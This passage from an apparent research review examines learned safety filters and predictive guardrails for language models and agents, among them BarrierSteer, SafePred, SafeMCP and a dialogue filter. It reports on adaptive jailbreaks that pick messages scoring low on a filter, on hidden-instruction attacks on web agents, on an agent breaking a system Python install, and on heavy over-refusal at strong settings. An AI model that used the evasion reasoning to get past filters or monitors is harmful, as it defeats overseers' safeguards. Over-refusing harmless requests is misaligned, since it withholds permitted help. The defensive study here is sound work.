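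In a separate test, combining 14 barriers, each for a different kind of harm, reduced Qwen's harmful responses from 22.8 to 0.9 percent. A single barrier reduced them to 4.7 percent on average.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Suppose a filter is calibrated to miss 1 percent of harmful requests. This rate applies only to requests like those in the calibration data. Even at that rate, an attacker who tries 100 independent variations has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and one who learns from each rejection can do better. Attackers look for the filter's errors deliberately, unlike an optimiser that finds a model's errors as a side effect of seeking reward.

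Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because an attacker's messages are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Once the engineer has set the filter's threshold, the attacker chooses messages that pass it. Calibration data collected before the filter existed cannot include messages selected this way.

Collecting new attacks and recalibrating helps only until attackers change their methods again. The transfer rule described earlier needs a bound on how much attackers change their behaviour when the threshold changes. There may be no useful bound, because an attacker can switch to an entirely different approach after a tiny change. Reweighting old cases also fails if they don't include the new kind of attack. An adaptive margin can still control the long-run share of misses, but only if someone recognises each miss, which happens after the attacker has received the harmful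 answer.

The BarrierSteer tests on Qwen show how misleading familiar attacks can be when someone chooses a setting:

| Steering strength α | Familiar attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 57% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 13% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1% | 70% |

Adaptive attacks succeed more than twice as often at 0.001 as at 0.01, but an engineer with data only on familiar attacks would see no reason to prefer 0.01. At 0.3, the model resists nearly all attacks but refuses most of the harmless requests in the test.

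Hu and colleagues also tested their dialogue filter against an adaptive attack, and the attack success rate rose only from 43.0 to 43.5 percent. The attacker sampled three messages per turn and sent the one with the highest barrier score, the one the filter was most likely to reject. An attacker trying to get past the filter would instead choose a harmful message with a low score, so the test gives little evidence of robustness.

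### Predicting the effects of an agent's actions

Software agents can cause delayed harm without an attacker. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The change works, but it breaks other services that depend on the old version.

SafePred checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out:

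1. A second language model, acting as the world model, receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, recent steps and a list of safety rules.
2. It describes the immediate effect on the screen and the likely longer-term effect on the task, then lists the rules that the action would break.
3. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.
4. If the score is within a set limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

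The world model makes its long-term prediction in a single step because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when a screen can change unexpectedly.

The tests used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety risks, the system raised the share of tasks that followed the rules from 87 to 99 percent and the share completed from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent, compliance rose from 55 to 98 percent and completion from 63 to 98 percent. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that evaluates only the current situation, reached 93 percent compliance on both benchmarks.

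The evidence on long-term risks is weaker. The agent already followed the rules in 41 of OS-Harm's 44 long-term-risk tasks without SafePred, and in all 44 with it. The paper gives a completion rate of 35 percent for these tasks, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. The other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it, so most of the improvement in completed tasks came from the short-term cases.

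Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller world model on about 1,500 predictions by larger ones, again using OS-Harm tasks. Compliance was similar with this model and a much larger one. But the smaller model may copy mistakes in the predictions it was trained on, and because OS-Harm supplied both the training data and the test tasks, the result does not show how the model would handle unfamiliar tasks.

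*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a world model on recorded next states. Its filter sits on the server that gives an agent its tools. The filter blocks calls it predicts will be unsafe and removes tools that could cause a failure once the agent enters its next state. It also has a category for states in which nothing has gone wrong but some available tool could do serious harm. The training data include trajectories that the researchers altered so that the agents in them seek dangerous levels of access, which ordinary recordings may rarely show.

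### Do predictions make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined how much predictions contribute to an agent's safety. They compared three settings:

- No Prediction: the agent acts without a world model.
- Prediction-Informed: the agent may ask a world model about an action but can ignore the answer.
- Prediction-Constrained: a gate checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then proposes another action, which the gate also checks.

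The agents used four language models. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and world model. HarnessAudit contains office-style workflows with limits on tools, data and the flow of information. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a fan, where the agent should first switch it off. Each cell gives the results for No Prediction, Prediction-Informed and Prediction-Constrained, in that order:

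| Model | HarnessAudit: safety adherence (0–100) | HarnessAudit: task completion (0–100) | IS-Bench: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

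Constraining the agent raised safety adherence for all four models on HarnessAudit. On IS-Bench, confirmed safe success, which requires the agent to finish the task and pass every safety check, rose only for Gemini. It also rose slightly for GPT-5.6-Terra if runs with inconclusive checks are excluded.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. Three sets of runs with Qwen3.5-27B and no predictions gave safety adherence scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so Gemini's 2.7-point gain on HarnessAudit is not much larger than ordinary variation. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model on IS-Bench, so predictions cannot have caused its 5.5-point drop in safe success in the Prediction-Informed setting. The clearest effects of the gate are the large gains for Qwen and GLM on HarnessAudit and for Gemini on IS-Bench, along with GLM's losses in task completion and safe success.

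Optional advice helped little. On HarnessAudit, agents asked for a prediction in 25 to 47 percent of tasks and changed their next action after about 90 percent of the predictions, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0 to 20 percent. Agents sometimes treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks.

The gate more than tripled token use. On HarnessAudit, an average task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with optional advice and 850,000 with the gate. On IS-Bench, the figures were about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000.

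### Risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately by giving seven models the first part of recorded runs and asking whether a particular later action would be unsafe. That action was up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and up to three on IS-Bench, counting the proposed action as the first.

They measured both accuracy and recall, the share of unsafe actions that a model identifies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are unsafe, and a model identifies 10 of them with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 96 percent, but its recall is only 20 percent.

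Several models had much lower recall after the first action, even when their accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, recall was lower at every later step than at the first in all four test conditions, although it did not fall steadily. The performance of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, declined comparatively little when it judged later risks directly. Giving models the full safety rules could improve recall.

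The earlier bound for multi-step prediction leaves out one source of these errors. In robot planning, the planned actions are already known, but these models also had to predict what the agent would do next. A missed risk may therefore come from mispredicting the agent's behaviour rather than the environment.

### Corrupted and verified predictions

Zhao and colleagues then changed what the gate and the agent received. These results are for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit:

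| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text left the gate's original risk judgement in place, as did three other changes in the experiment, which removed, damaged or padded the explanation. The gate can therefore keep adherence high without a useful explanation, but the agent needs one to find another way to finish the task. Because the risk judgement remained, the continued safety gain does not mean that the prediction was irrelevant.

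With the judgement reversed, the gate tended to block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. The agent got the best safety score in the table but completed very little. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

The sandbox test, which runs the proposed action in a copy of the current state and checks the result, comes closest to checking true feasibility in advance. A robot cannot do this, but software often can, unless the action affects people or systems outside the copy. Safety adherence was about the same as with the learned prediction, so one-step prediction error was probably not the main cause of the remaining violations. Zhao and colleagues note that checking one action correctly does not prevent a later unsafe decision.

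### Which remedies researchers have tried

The most common remedy is to widen the training data. The dialogue filter learned from four attack methods and BarrierSteer from nine, and SafeMCP added altered trajectories. When Hu and colleagues left two attack methods out of the training data, the filter still reduced those attacks' success rate against Llama-3-8B from about 41 percent to between 15 and 18 percent. The later results on FITD and X-Teaming show that transfer to unseen attacks is unreliable.

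The dialogue filter, BarrierSteer and SafePred were not repeatedly refitted on data from the filtered system. Hu and colleagues suggest online adaptation as future work. Repeated refitting would need attackers who respond to each new version, since repeating the original attacks would miss the shift that the filter causes. For agents without an attacker, a sandbox could supply the true next states at little risk.

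The thresholds also lack statistical calibration. Hu and colleagues recommended a value for η after comparing results on their test attacks, and suggest conformal prediction as a possible next step. Tran and colleagues chose α partly because it worked against the adaptive attack, so their results for that attack may be somewhat optimistic. SafePred uses a preset risk limit.

The certification test described earlier would work here without assumptions about the model. For a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, it allows at most 4 successful attacks in 200 new conversations. With η = 0.001, ActorAttack succeeded 3 times in 200 against Microsoft's Phi-4 and 7 times in 200 against GPT-4o. If a new test gave the same counts, only Phi-4 would pass. Its certificate would cover only ActorAttack as it was during the test, while Crescendo still succeeded against the filtered Phi-4 in 15.5 percent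 of cases.
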